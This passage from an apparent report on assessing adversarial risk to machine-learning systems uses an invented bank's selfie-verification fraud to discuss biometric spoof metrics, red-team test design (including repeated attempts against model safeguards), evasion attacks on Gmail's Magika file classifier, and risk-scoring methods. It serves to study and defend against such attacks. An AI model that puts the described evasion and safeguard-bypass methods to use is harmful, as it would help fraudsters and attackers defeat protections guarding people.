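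ISO also separates functional testing from vulnerability assessment. In a functional test, the evaluator tests the product with a standard set of fakes and checks that the error rate stays within the permitted range. In a vulnerability assessment, the evaluator tries to defeat the product by any method within the chosen attack potential. A product can pass the functional test and still fail the evaluation if the evaluator makes a "golden fake" that works repeatedly. This matters for the bank because a ring that finds one reliable method will keep using it.

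### Error rates and pass marks for face checks

ISO uses the term "presentation attack" for an attempt to fool a biometric system at its sensor. It groups fakes made by the same method into "species", so printed photos are one species and silicone masks another. Biometric testers report several error rates instead of the single accuracy figure that other testers might report.

| Rate | What it measures | At the bank |
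|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of fakes that the detector takes for live people | Fakes with a high live-person score |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for fakes | Real people with a low live-person score |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of fakes of one species that the whole system accepts | Fakes that pass both the live-person check and the face comparison |
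| False accept rate (FAR) | Share of impostors accepted when they simply show their own faces | People who pass as someone else without trying |
| False reject rate (FRR) | Share of genuine users that the system refuses | Genuine applicants refused |

ISO also defines versions of APCER and IAPAR for a given attack potential, which connect the error rate to the effort behind the attack.

A system with a low false acceptance rate (FAR) can still be vulnerable to fraud. Biggio, Fumera and Roli showed this for a system that checked both face and fingerprint, using recorded scores from 517 people. At one setting, the system accepted 90% of genuine users and only one impostor in 1,000. When they gave the impostors the face scores of the people they were impersonating, as if each had a perfect replica of the face, the system accepted 10% of them. With perfect fingerprint replicas instead, it accepted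 about 70%.

Designers had commonly assumed that an attacker would need to fake both traits. The researchers acknowledge that assuming perfect replicas may be too pessimistic, so actual fakes would probably succeed less often.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies sign-in and identity-checking products, likewise warns that FAR provides no information about dedicated attacks, and it sets a separate limit on the share of fakes a product may accept. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), version 4.1, requires accredited laboratories to test each product with 14 species of fake. Biometric sign-in components may accept up to 15% of the fakes of each species at the lower certification levels and 7% at the higher ones. For products that compare a selfie with an identity document, as the bank's does, the limit is 7% for each species and 4% for all species together.

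iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), from a testing laboratory, describes a limit that looks much stricter. At iBeta's Level 2, only 1% of fakes could get through. The laboratory used five species, typically including silicone, latex or resin masks, and spent at most $300 on materials for each. Without knowing how good the fakes were, nobody can tell whether 1% in this test is harder to achieve than 7% in FIDO's. The bank's ring could spend far more than $300 on one mask, so neither figure predicts its success rate.

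The number of attempts limits what a test can show. iBeta's 750 attempts on the live-person check come to 150 per species. If none of the 150 succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2% at 95% confidence. At that success rate, a ring that sent the bank 200 applications a month would open about four accounts a month.

In July 2024, FIDO Alliance (2024) certified a face-checking product from iProov with a FAR of 0.021%, an FRR of 0.14% and an IAPAR of 0.00%. The IAPAR is a good result, but only for the species the laboratory tried. The certificate is valid until January 2028, and fraudsters will have better tools by then.

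The FIDO Alliance has often changed its tests. A January 2018 draft allowed a spoof acceptance rate of 20% for most attack types and up to 50% for the rest. The limit became 7% in 2020. The alliance then added a 15% level in 2021 and tests with deepfake video in 2023. A bank comparing two certificates should therefore check which version of the rules each product passed.

The ISO standard covers only attacks at the sensor, such as the ring playing a synthetic video on a screen in front of the phone. It does not cover the ring feeding the video into the app without using the camera, or bribing the reviewer, so the bank has to test those routes separately.

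### What Zhang's attributes change in a test

Zhang derives advice on test design from each of the taxonomy's six attributes, and the advice also applies to tests against people who attack a model.

| Attribute | Zhang's advice | Applied to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Match the testers' methods to the adversary's skill, and record the choice beforehand | Only testers imitating the ring with the copy calculate attacks from the model's parameters |
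| Prior domain knowledge | Give testers hints for the steps the adversary already knows | Tell them how the bank treats borderline scores, if the ring would know |
| Organisational capacity | Run several sessions and divide the work among testers | Let the team share what it learned from each refusal |
| Operational infrastructure | Justify how the test environment matches the adversary's | Use the phones and rooms that a ring would have |
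| Financial capacity | Set a budget to match the adversary's | Allow $50,000 for the ring |
| Time horizon | Allow time for testers to get used to the environment | Let them practise with the app before counting attempts |

The hints keep the defence from looking more effective than it is. Suppose a model refuses to help with the third step of a harmful task, but testers who lack the adversary's training get stuck on the first. They never reach the safeguard, and the evaluators may wrongly conclude that the model is of no use to the adversary.

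Zhang's two example adversaries also call for different participants and schedules. For the radicalised researcher, Zhang suggests testers with a doctorate or similar expertise instead of second-year undergraduates. For the criminal group, Zhang suggests several sessions in a row.

Zhang also asks whether evaluators spend enough on testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models succeeded more often at cyberattack tasks when evaluators paid for them to process more text. Evaluations with small budgets therefore underestimated what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

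### Five tries or a hundred

Evaluators of generative models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If each try has a probability *p* of success and the tries are independent:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then about 5% in five attempts (pass@5) and about 63% in 100 attempts (pass@100). An evaluator who reports only pass@5 assumes that the attacker will give up, run out of money or lose access after five tries.

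Zhang uses this choice to show why it matters that AI developers' safety policies describe adversaries vaguely. Several policies call for realistic tests, but readers can't tell whether five or a hundred tries would be realistic. A profile can help settle the number of tries. The bank's opportunist gets five selfies, and the ring gets 1,000 a month.

Tries are rarely independent, so the formula is only a guide. It overstates the danger if the bank's camera check always catches a particular mask, because showing that mask a hundred times achieves nothing. It understates the danger if the attacker learns from each refusal, because later tries are then more likely to succeed. Testers can avoid the problem by each making a hundred tries and counting how many testers succeed at least once.

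### Gmail's file sorter under several attackers

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tests part of Gmail under several assumptions about the attacker. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file, then sends the file to a malware scanner specialised for that type. If an attacker makes Magika misidentify a file, the wrong scanner may examine it and miss the malware.

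Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same parameters, so it was realistic to assume that an attacker had white-box access. The researchers took 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised, and measured how often they could make it misidentify a file by changing a given number of bytes. For seven common file types, they also required that the altered file still work. They then trained private versions of the model and attacked those without access to the parameters.

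| Attacker | Bytes changed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the model, may change any byte | 5 | 90% |
| Knows the model, file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| Has one substitute for a privately retrained model | 10 | 35% |
| Has 512 substitutes, against the final defence | 50 | 20% |

Keeping a retrained model private protected it only against an attacker with limited computing power. When the researchers trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled them all at once, the attack became nearly as effective as one with full knowledge. A tester who stopped at the third row might have missed this and concluded that the defence was good.

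The researchers next hid which parts of a file the model read. An attacker with thousands of substitute models still succeeded more than 90% of the time. An adaptive attacker, who first sent test files to narrow down the hidden settings, needed less computing to find attacks that worked. A test without an adaptive attacker would have overstated the computing needed to beat this defence.

Adversarial training worked against small changes but, as usual, lowered accuracy on unmodified inputs. That accuracy fell from 99% to 97% after training against ten-byte changes and to below 90% after training against 15-byte changes. When an attacker changed more bytes than the developers had trained for, nearly every attack succeeded.

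The final defence scrambles the input with a secret key before the model reads it, and Google now uses it in Gmail. The 20% in the table applies to attackers who work from substitute models. Nasr and colleagues report that an attacker who queries the target model directly does better, and that one who has the model and its key could defeat the defence.

They also concede that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious file, so an attacker can change 1,000 almost as easily as ten. Their graphs of attack success against the number of substitute models are more useful for a risk assessment, because training substitutes costs money. Most of their results measure whether Magika misidentifies a file, not whether malware is delivered. They did show that one malicious file could pass through the whole of Gmail, which meant getting past other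 checks as well.

### Results that depend on the testers

The Gmail results changed with the testers' computing budget. When people work with a model, the results also depend on who they are. Zhang cites RAND research on tests of AI in biology, which found that small differences in participants' expertise and resources could have large, unexpected effects.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model's performance varies with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. It describes two studies of AI's help with work on viruses. In one, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with people with only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the work.

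The results are compatible, since writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out. But an assessor who read only one of the studies would reach a very different view of what a novice could do depending on which one they read. CSIS recommends separate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model.

A test report should therefore describe the testers as well as the result. ISO requires evaluators of biometric systems to report the know-how, time and materials needed to make their fakes, how much practice the people presenting them had, and whether instructions for making the fakes are public. With these details, the bank could judge whether the ring it faces would do better or worse than the laboratory.

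### What one accuracy figure conceals

Suppose the bank receives 100,000 applications in a month. It has measured the error rate for each group of applicants in tests, and its fraud team has estimated the size of each group.

| Applicants | Applications | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine customers | 98,800 | 2% refused | 1,976 |
| Opportunists | 1,000 | 0.5% accepted | 5 |
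| Fraud ring | 200 | 12% accepted | 24 |
| All | 100,000 | 2.0% | 2,005 |

The bank decides 97,995 applications correctly, so its overall accuracy is 98.0%. Its clean accuracy, measured on genuine customers alone, is also 98.0%. The two figures are nearly identical even though 29 fraudulent applications succeed. The ring sends a sixth of the fraudulent applications but opens 24 of the 29 fraudulent accounts.

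Overall accuracy hardly changes when the ring improves, because the ring sends only 0.2% of applications. If it doubled its success rate to 24%, accuracy would still round to 98.0%. If all 200 of its applications succeeded, accuracy would be 97.8%. The bank could raise its accuracy to 98.8% by dropping the check and accepting everyone, since only 1,200 decisions would then be wrong.

Choosing software by accuracy could therefore make fraud worse. Suppose an update reduces the share of genuine customers refused from 2% to 1.9% but doubles the ring's success rate. Each month, the bank would wrongly refuse about 99 fewer customers, but the ring would open 48 accounts instead of 24. Accuracy would still rise to 98.1%.

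Combining the two kinds of fraudster is also misleading. The bank accepts 29 of 1,200 fraudulent applications, or 2.4%, which is below FIDO's 4% limit for all species together. But it accepts 12% of the ring's applications, well above the 7% limit for a single species. Laboratory attempts and real applications are not directly comparable, but the example shows why FIDO needs both limits. With only the combined limit, a product that stops almost every simple fake could pass while letting through many of the better ones.

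The bank should report clean accuracy of 98%, accuracy under attack of 99.5% against opportunists and 88% against the ring, the conditions under which its testers measured each figure, and the uncertainty. If the ring's 12% success rate comes from 24 successes in 200 test applications, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 17%, or 16 to 34 accounts a month.

The bank can't take these rates directly from its records, because a fraudster who gets through looks like any other customer until the bank discovers the fraud. The month's figures also exclude the ring with a copy of the model, because the bank has never seen such a ring. If the bank weighted its test results by the number of applications from each attacker, the ring would get zero weight. Its curve therefore has to be reported separately, however badly the model does against it, so that the bank can judge how likely such a ring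 is and what its accounts would cost.

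## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

The bank's tests found acceptance rates of 0.5% for opportunistic fraudsters and 12% for the fraud ring. To decide how much a defence is worth, the bank has to convert these rates into money, which requires estimates that testing the model can't provide.

### Three probabilities

An attack costs the bank money only if someone tries it, it succeeds, and its success does harm. Each step has its own probability, and the evidence for each comes from a different source.

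| Probability | Main evidence | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries the attack | The adversary profile, and records of past attempts | How many applications the ring sends |
| The attempt succeeds | Tests under the conditions in the profile | The share of those applications that the bank accepts |
| Success does harm | Records of past losses, and the limits and monitoring around the model | The share of false accounts that the ring uses before staff freeze them |

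NIST's risk guide combines success and harm in one estimate, the chance that an attack does harm once it has started. The bank would do better to estimate them separately, because a false account costs little if staff freeze it before any money moves, and the people who test the model don't know how often staff do this in time.

Attackers usually try more than once, so the bank can replace the chance of an attempt with the expected number of attempts:

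$$\text{expected loss} = N \times s \times h \times c$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a period, *s* is the share that succeed, *h* is the share of successes that do harm, and *c* is the average cost of each harmful success. People can easily mistake one of these factors for the whole risk. For example, a vendor who advertises 99% accuracy under attack has reported only *s*, and a manager who is reassured because only one application in 500 comes from the ring has considered only *N*.

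### The bank's losses

Suppose the bank's staff freeze one in five of the opportunists' accounts in time, and the bank loses €2,500 on each of the others. Suppose they also freeze half of the ring's accounts in time, and the bank loses €20,000 on each of the rest. The average loss per account opened is then €2,000 for the opportunists and €10,000 for the ring. Like the bank's other figures, these are invented.

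| Attacker | Applications a month | Accepted | Accounts opened | Average loss per account | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | €2,000 | €10,000 |
| Fraud ring | 200 | 12% | 24 | €10,000 | €240,000 |

The ring causes 96% of the loss. If staff could freeze three-quarters of its accounts in time instead of half, the monthly loss from the ring would fall to €120,000 without any change to the model.

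The estimated monthly loss of €240,000 is uncertain. The test of 200 applications was consistent with a true success rate of 8% to 17%, which puts the loss between €160,000 and €340,000. The number of attempts is harder to estimate, because the fraud team never sees the applications that went undetected. If the true number could be anything from 100 to 400, that uncertainty alone puts the loss between €120,000 and €480,000, and further testing of the model would not narrow this range.

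Suppose that the ring with a copy of the model would send 600 applications over three months and that 95% of them would succeed. It would open 570 accounts and cost the bank €5.7 million. If the chance of this happening is 1% a year, the average cost is €57,000 a year, less than half of what the opportunists cost.

The average helps the bank decide how much to spend on protecting the model's files, but the bank also has to consider whether it could absorb a loss of €5.7 million. The 1% probability is the weakest figure in the calculation, because the bank has never seen such a ring. At 0.1% the average is €5,700 a year, and at 5% it is €285,000. A measure that reliably prevents the theft for €4,000 a year is worth buying anywhere in that range. Whether one that costs €100,000 a year is worth buying depends on the bank's guess at the probability.

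The harm estimate also affects the result. The €5.7 million assumes that nobody at the bank notices anything for three months. If staff noticed after one month, the loss would be €1.9 million.

### FRAME: a score from a questionnaire

A company with no specialists in attacks on AI might prefer a tool that produces the estimate for it. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes one in which the system's owner fills in a questionnaire and the software returns a ranked list of attacks, each scored from 0 to 10.

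1. The owner chooses one threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven ask how severe various failures would be, 18 ask about conditions that help or hinder an attacker, and four describe the model. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system.
2. For each of nearly 80 attacks, FRAME has a list of the conditions that matter, such as how easily the threat actor can alter the training data or how much feedback the model gives. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1. The software multiplies the relevant numbers to get the attack's feasibility.
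3. It takes the logarithm of each feasibility and rescales the results, so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. It does this separately for digital attacks and for physical ones.
4. It looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published research. If no record matches the system exactly, it relaxes the match step by step and gives closer matches more weight.
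5. It combines feasibility, success rate and impact.

The last step uses these formulas:

$$L(a) = 1-(1-F_{d}R_{d})(1-F_{p}R_{p}) \qquad S(a)=\min\big(10\times L(a)\times I(a),\;10\big)$$

*F* is the rescaled feasibility of attack *a*, *R* is its published success rate, *I* is the impact and *S* is the score. The letters *d* and *p* stand for digital and physical. If a physical attack on the bank had a feasibility of 0.9, a published success rate of 30% and an impact of 0.8, and no digital version were possible, *L* would be 0.27 and *S* would be 2.16.

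Some attacks score zero by rule. White-box attacks, for instance, score zero unless the threat actor has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings. The bank would therefore have to fill in the questionnaire once for the fraud ring and again for the ring with a copy of the model.

FRAME has advantages over a robustness figure alone because it accounts for who is attacking and what they can access, and it covers poisoning, theft and slowdowns as well as evasion. However, its score can't replace the three probabilities.

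None of the 18 conditions concerns motive or how many times the attacker will try. The owner picks a threat actor, and the calculation then assumes that this actor attacks. A ring that sends the bank 200 applications a month would get the same score as a ring that has never heard of the bank, if both had the same access. The specialists who reviewed FRAME noticed part of this gap and suggested a question about how many queries an attack needs.

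The success rates come from a collection of papers that a language model read and summarised. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the records by hand and found an average accuracy score of 0.8. More than half of the papers concern computer vision. Even an accurately recorded rate may not carry over to a real product, as Wang and colleagues found when they tried published road-sign attacks on commercial cars.

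### What the rescaling does

The rescaling in step 3 compares each attack only with the others on the same list. Suppose three attacks on one system have feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. These are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so they become 1, 0.5 and 0. On a better protected system, the same attacks are each a hundred times less feasible, at 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005. They also become 1, 0.5 and 0, so the two systems get identical scores if the success rates and impacts are the same.

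A system that scores 6 isn't necessarily in more danger than one that scores 3. Scores for two threat actors attacking the same system can't be compared either, because each actor has its own questionnaire and its own rescaling. The scores can't be used to merge the risks of several models into one list in order of severity, although Shapira and colleagues suggest that a company could do this. A defence that made every attack harder to the same degree would leave all the scores unchanged.

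Multiplying the conditions together also tends to give attacks with more conditions a lower feasibility. If every answer is 0.7, an attack with four relevant conditions gets a feasibility of 0.24 and one with ten gets 0.03, before rescaling. The paper presents this as intended, on the grounds that an attack with fewer requirements is easier. But the result also depends on how finely the person who drew up the list divided the conditions.

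### The impact formula

The paper prints the impact formula as:

$$I(a)=\prod_{i}\big(1-\text{Score}(i)\big)$$

Score(*i*) is the severity, from 0 to 1, of each kind of harm that the attack causes. According to the text, impact increases with the number and severity of harms, but in the printed formula it decreases. One harm with a severity of 0.8 gives an impact of 0.2, and adding another with a severity of 0.5 lowers it to 0.1. A harm with a severity of 1 gives an impact of zero, which would remove the worst attacks from the list.

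The formula was probably meant to be one minus this product, like the formula for *L*. That version gives 0.8 for the single harm and 0.9 for the pair. The published rankings also fit this version better, since they put the attacks that system owners cared most about at the top. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should use the corrected version.

FRAME also overstates how much adversarial training reduces risk. The software multiplies an attack's old score by the success rate that researchers measured against trained models, but the old score already includes the old success rate. Suppose an attack scores 6.0 and training cuts its success rate from 60% to 30%. FRAME's new score is 1.8, but because training has halved the attack's chances, the score should be about 3.0.

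### How the developers validated it

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems: a model that ranks product reviews, a malware classifier for email, a controller that steers traffic in a mobile network, an image-quality ranker, a satellite beam scheduler and a product-relevance classifier. Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire. The same people then said whether they agreed that the five highest-scoring attacks were the most serious.

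Three specialists in attacks on machine learning also read the description of each system and FRAME's results, then completed one joint assessment after discussing them. On average, they rated the overall accuracy of the rankings 9 out of 10. For individual attacks, they rated score accuracy 9.2 and relevance 8.9.

For the review-ranking model, the threat actor was someone posing as a buyer. The highest-scoring attack, at 5.98, was to submit many versions of a review and watch where each one appeared on the page. Attacks that slowed the system down ranked third, at 2.85. The owners agreed with this order because users would quickly notice a slow site but might never notice a manipulated ranking.

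These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The reviewers saw FRAME's answer before giving their own, and it is easier to agree with a sensible list than to produce the same one independently. The three specialists gave one joint opinion, so nobody can tell how much they differed. No one compared the scores with attacks that actually happened. The exercise does suggest the lists were plausible, and a bank with no specialists could reasonably use such a list to decide what to test, but it should not use the scores to decide how much to spend.

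### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, approach the spending question directly. They compare an ordinary model with one that its developers have trained to resist attacks. Their model has five quantities:

- *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- *z* is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
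- *p* is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- *c*ₙ is the cost of an error on an ordinary input.
- *c*ₐ is the cost of an error on an attacker's input.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that attacks on the robust model cause errors only at its usual rate. The two models cost the same when:

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the cost of errors with the ordinary model and the right side is the cost with the robust one. Solving for *z* gives the most accuracy worth giving up. (The paper's own simplified equation has lost a *z*, so this version starts from the equation above.)

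$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this becomes *z* = *pA*. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If an error on an attacker's input is ten times as harmful, the general formula allows a loss of 8.7 points, so the robust model would need only 86.3% accuracy.

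Robust training also requires extra computation, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. Suppose a model makes a million predictions in its lifetime, accuracy is 95%, 1% of inputs are attacks, and the robust version gives up half a point of accuracy. The robust version then makes 4,500 fewer errors overall. If it costs an extra €1 million to train, it saves money only when each error costs more than about €222. If it gives up more accuracy than *pA* (the share of attacks times accuracy, here 0.95 points), and the two kinds of error cost the same, it cannot save money.

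From this, Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should first try other measures, such as restricting who can use a model or retraining it often. They rate nine combinations of attack and access for a typical company, and consider only evasion with black-box or gray-box access realistic. They put *p* near zero for all poisoning and all white-box attacks, partly because anyone who can get that much access usually has an easier way to do damage. Their conclusion depends heavily on these ratings, which are their own judgements. They make exceptions for governments, financial institutions and companies whose models many others build on, so they would not treat the bank as a typical company.

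They also recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions, which is one of the few ways to measure *p* without relying on an attacker getting caught. If the bank investigated 1,000 randomly chosen applications and found none from the ring, the ring's share would probably be below 0.3%, or 300 applications a month. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the investigators can recognise fraud.

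The bank can use its own test results instead of assuming that every attack succeeds. Suppose a new defence would cut the ring's success rate from 12% to 2%. Of 200 applications, four would succeed instead of 24, and the monthly loss would fall from €240,000 to €40,000. If wrongly refusing a genuine customer costs the bank €100, the €200,000 saved would cover the cost of wrongly refusing 2,000 more, or about two percentage points of clean accuracy. If the bank counted every error as equally costly, preventing 20 frauds would justify only 20 more refusals, or 0.02 points.

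This calculation assumes a fixed number of attacks, but a ring that finds its success rate cut may send more applications. If it sent 600 instead of 200, 12 would succeed and the loss would be €120,000. The saving would then offset a drop of only 1.2 points in clean accuracy. A defence that lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points would therefore lose money, although it looked worthwhile at 200 applications.

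### Cox's objection to multiplying

Several US counterterrorism methods for deciding which infrastructure to protect used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula leaves out correlations between the three factors, that the resulting risks don't add up properly, and that the scores can't show how best to divide a budget. He also considered the numbers subjective and ambiguous.

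Multiplying the averages underestimates the bank's loss if the number of applications and the success rate are positively correlated. Suppose that in half of all months the ring has a good video tool, sends 350 applications and succeeds with 22% of them. In the other months it has a poor tool, sends 50 and succeeds with 2%. The averages are still 200 applications and 12%, and multiplying them gives 24 accounts a month. The true average is 39, because the ring applies most when it is most likely to succeed. The average loss is €390,000 a month, not €240,000.

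Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that an attacker may know things the defender doesn't, or may act on the defender's own analysis. An attacker who learns how the defender has ranked five possible attacks might choose the third, because the top two are defended against and the bottom two seldom work. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker had reacted to it, which doesn't happen with natural hazards such as earthquakes.

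An attacker can also do research before choosing an attack. In one example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. Either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. Since B looks better for the attacker, the formula suggests defending only against B, which would save 540,000 lives on average. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, defending against both would save more, 576,000 on average.

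Their most useful example for a system like the bank's concerns past success rates. The figures are hypothetical.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Attack B works better than A for both groups, and it looks weak in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. A defender who has only that row will conclude that A is the more dangerous attack and strengthen the defences against it. If this pushes attackers towards B, the success rate within each group will roughly double.

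The bank would make the same mistake if it recorded success rates by type of fake without noting who had used each type. A profile protects against this by keeping the ring's results separate from the opportunists', but it doesn't help with differences within the ring that the bank doesn't know about.

### Replies to Cox

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sound way to break risk into parts. It found that the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which multiply the three factors, were close to the best available. It rejected multiplying them for terrorism, because there the factors depend on each other, so a choice that affects one changes the others. It said analysts can in principle still multiply if they estimate each factor conditionally,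 though this doesn't capture the feedback between factors.

The bank can account for the correlation in its figures by multiplying separately for months with the good tool and months with the poor one, then averaging, which gives 39 accounts. This method doesn't help with a ring that triples its applications after a new defence, unless the bank re-estimates the number of applications for each defence it considers.

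Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins defended the formula in a letter to the same journal. According to Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Ezell and Collins argued that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

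They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice. They also cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting to argue that expert predictions of what adversaries will do are slightly worse than random guesses. That worry is reasonable for terrorism, where attacks are few, but less convincing for fraud or software flaws, where defenders have thousands of recorded attempts and can check their forecasts every month, as the developers of EPSS did. The bank's estimate of 200 applications a month is much better supported than its estimate of a 1% chance of a stolen model.

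When experts must guess, the National Research Council committee advised, they should write down their assumptions about attackers' intentions and abilities, record disagreements, and check later who was right. The committee also reported that officials had cut the weight given to threat in some grant programmes from 0.20 to 0.10, so that priorities would depend less on such guesses.

### Adversarial risk analysis

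Cox suggested a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence and then chooses the defence that does best against those responses. David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks developed a related approach, adversarial risk analysis, in 2009. It also treats the attacker as a decision-maker but allows for the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker wants and believes. Standard game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims, or at least that both sides share the same beliefs about them.

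When the attacker can see the defence before choosing an attack, the defender picks:

$$d^{*}=\arg\max_{d}\sum_{a}p_D(a\mid d)\sum_{s}p_D(s\mid d,a)\,u_D(d,s)$$

- *d* is a possible defence, *a* is a possible attack (including none), and *s* is the outcome.
- *u*_D(*d*, *s*) is how good or bad the outcome is for the defender, counting the cost of the defence.
- *p*_D(*s* | *d*, *a*) is the chance of the outcome if the attacker makes that attack against that defence. Testing informs this.
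- *p*_D(*a* | *d*) is the chance that the attacker chooses that attack if the defender adopts that defence.
- "arg max" means the option that gives the highest value.

The defender gets *p*_D(*a* | *d*) by putting itself in the attacker's position:

$$p_D(a\mid d)=\Pr\left[a=\arg\max_{x}\sum_{s}P_A(s\mid d,x)\,U_A(x,s)\right]$$

*U*_A is what the attacker gains from each outcome and *P*_A is how likely the attacker thinks each outcome is. The defender doesn't know either, so it assigns probabilities to a range of possible values for each. An analyst draws one set of values at random, works out which attack would be best for the attacker, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often each attack is the best one.

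Suppose the fraud ring earns €5,000 from each account after paying the people who launder the money. It can use about 24 accounts a month, so at a 12% success rate it sends 200 applications. The bank thinks the stolen identity and video for each application cost the ring between €50 and €150, with every figure in that range equally likely.

If the success rate falls to 2%, an application earns the ring €100 on average. Half of the bank's range lies above that, so there is a 50% chance that the ring gives up. Otherwise the ring needs many more applications to get its accounts, and the bank believes it could find enough stolen identities for 600 applications. The bank's expected loss is half of the €120,000 a month it would lose if the ring continued, or €60,000 a month.

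The bank could also limit transfers from new accounts, which would halve both the ring's earnings and the bank's loss on each account.

| Defence | Average earnings per application | What the ring does | Bank's expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €600 | Sends 200 applications | €240,000 |
| Better detection of fakes | €100 | Gives up, or sends 600, with equal probability | €60,000 |
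| Transfer limit | €300 | Sends 200 applications | €120,000 |
| Both | €50 | Gives up | €0 |

If better detection lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points, the bank would also lose about €148,000 a month through refused customers, bringing the total to €208,000. The transfer limit alone would be the better choice as long as customers annoyed by it cost the bank less than €88,000 a month. A test of the face-checking model would show no benefit from the limit, because the ring's success rate would still be 12%.

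The table depends on the bank's guess about the ring's costs. If an application cost the ring between €20 and €80, the ring would always keep applying despite better detection, and the expected loss would be €120,000. The bank can refine its guess by looking up what criminals charge for stolen identities and video tools, but not by testing its model.

The result also depends on which of the ring's options the bank has included. With both defences in place, the ring gives up only if it has no other profitable option. Suppose a bribed reviewer could approve 20 accounts a month. With the transfer limit, each account would still earn the ring €2,500, giving it €50,000 a month to share with the reviewer. The bank would lose €100,000 a month, even though its fake detection worked as well as in the tests.

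## What attackers of AI systems are known to do

The bank had to guess what each fake application costs the fraud ring and how the ring would react to a new defence. Evidence of what real attackers have done can improve such guesses. Most of it comes from companies and government agencies, each of which sees only some of the attacks.

### Whether attackers use gradients

At a July 2022 seminar on machine-learning security at Dagstuhl, a conference centre in Germany, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". By then, researchers had published thousands of papers on the weaknesses of machine-learning models, and many of the attacks in them use the model's gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether anyone outside a laboratory attacks that way.

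A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, found no incident caused by gradient-based attacks or adversarial examples. On its own, this is weak evidence that attackers don't use these methods, because the database holds only what somebody noticed and reported. A victim who finds an altered input also usually can't tell how the attacker made it.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* examined data from a security company whose phishing detector was in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to sort. Most of these pages simply looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers studied a small subset of the rest by hand, and the paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The phishers had used decades-old tricks. In an example from outside this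 sample, a phisher copied Facebook's login page but put the logo in capitals and a different font.

The sample leaves out the attacks that worked best. If a phisher had adjusted a page until the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence, the experts would never have seen it. The bank would have the same problem if it studied only the doubtful selfies that its reviewers see, because the ring's best videos score too high to be reviewed.

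### Queries, hours and money

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 competition in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last.

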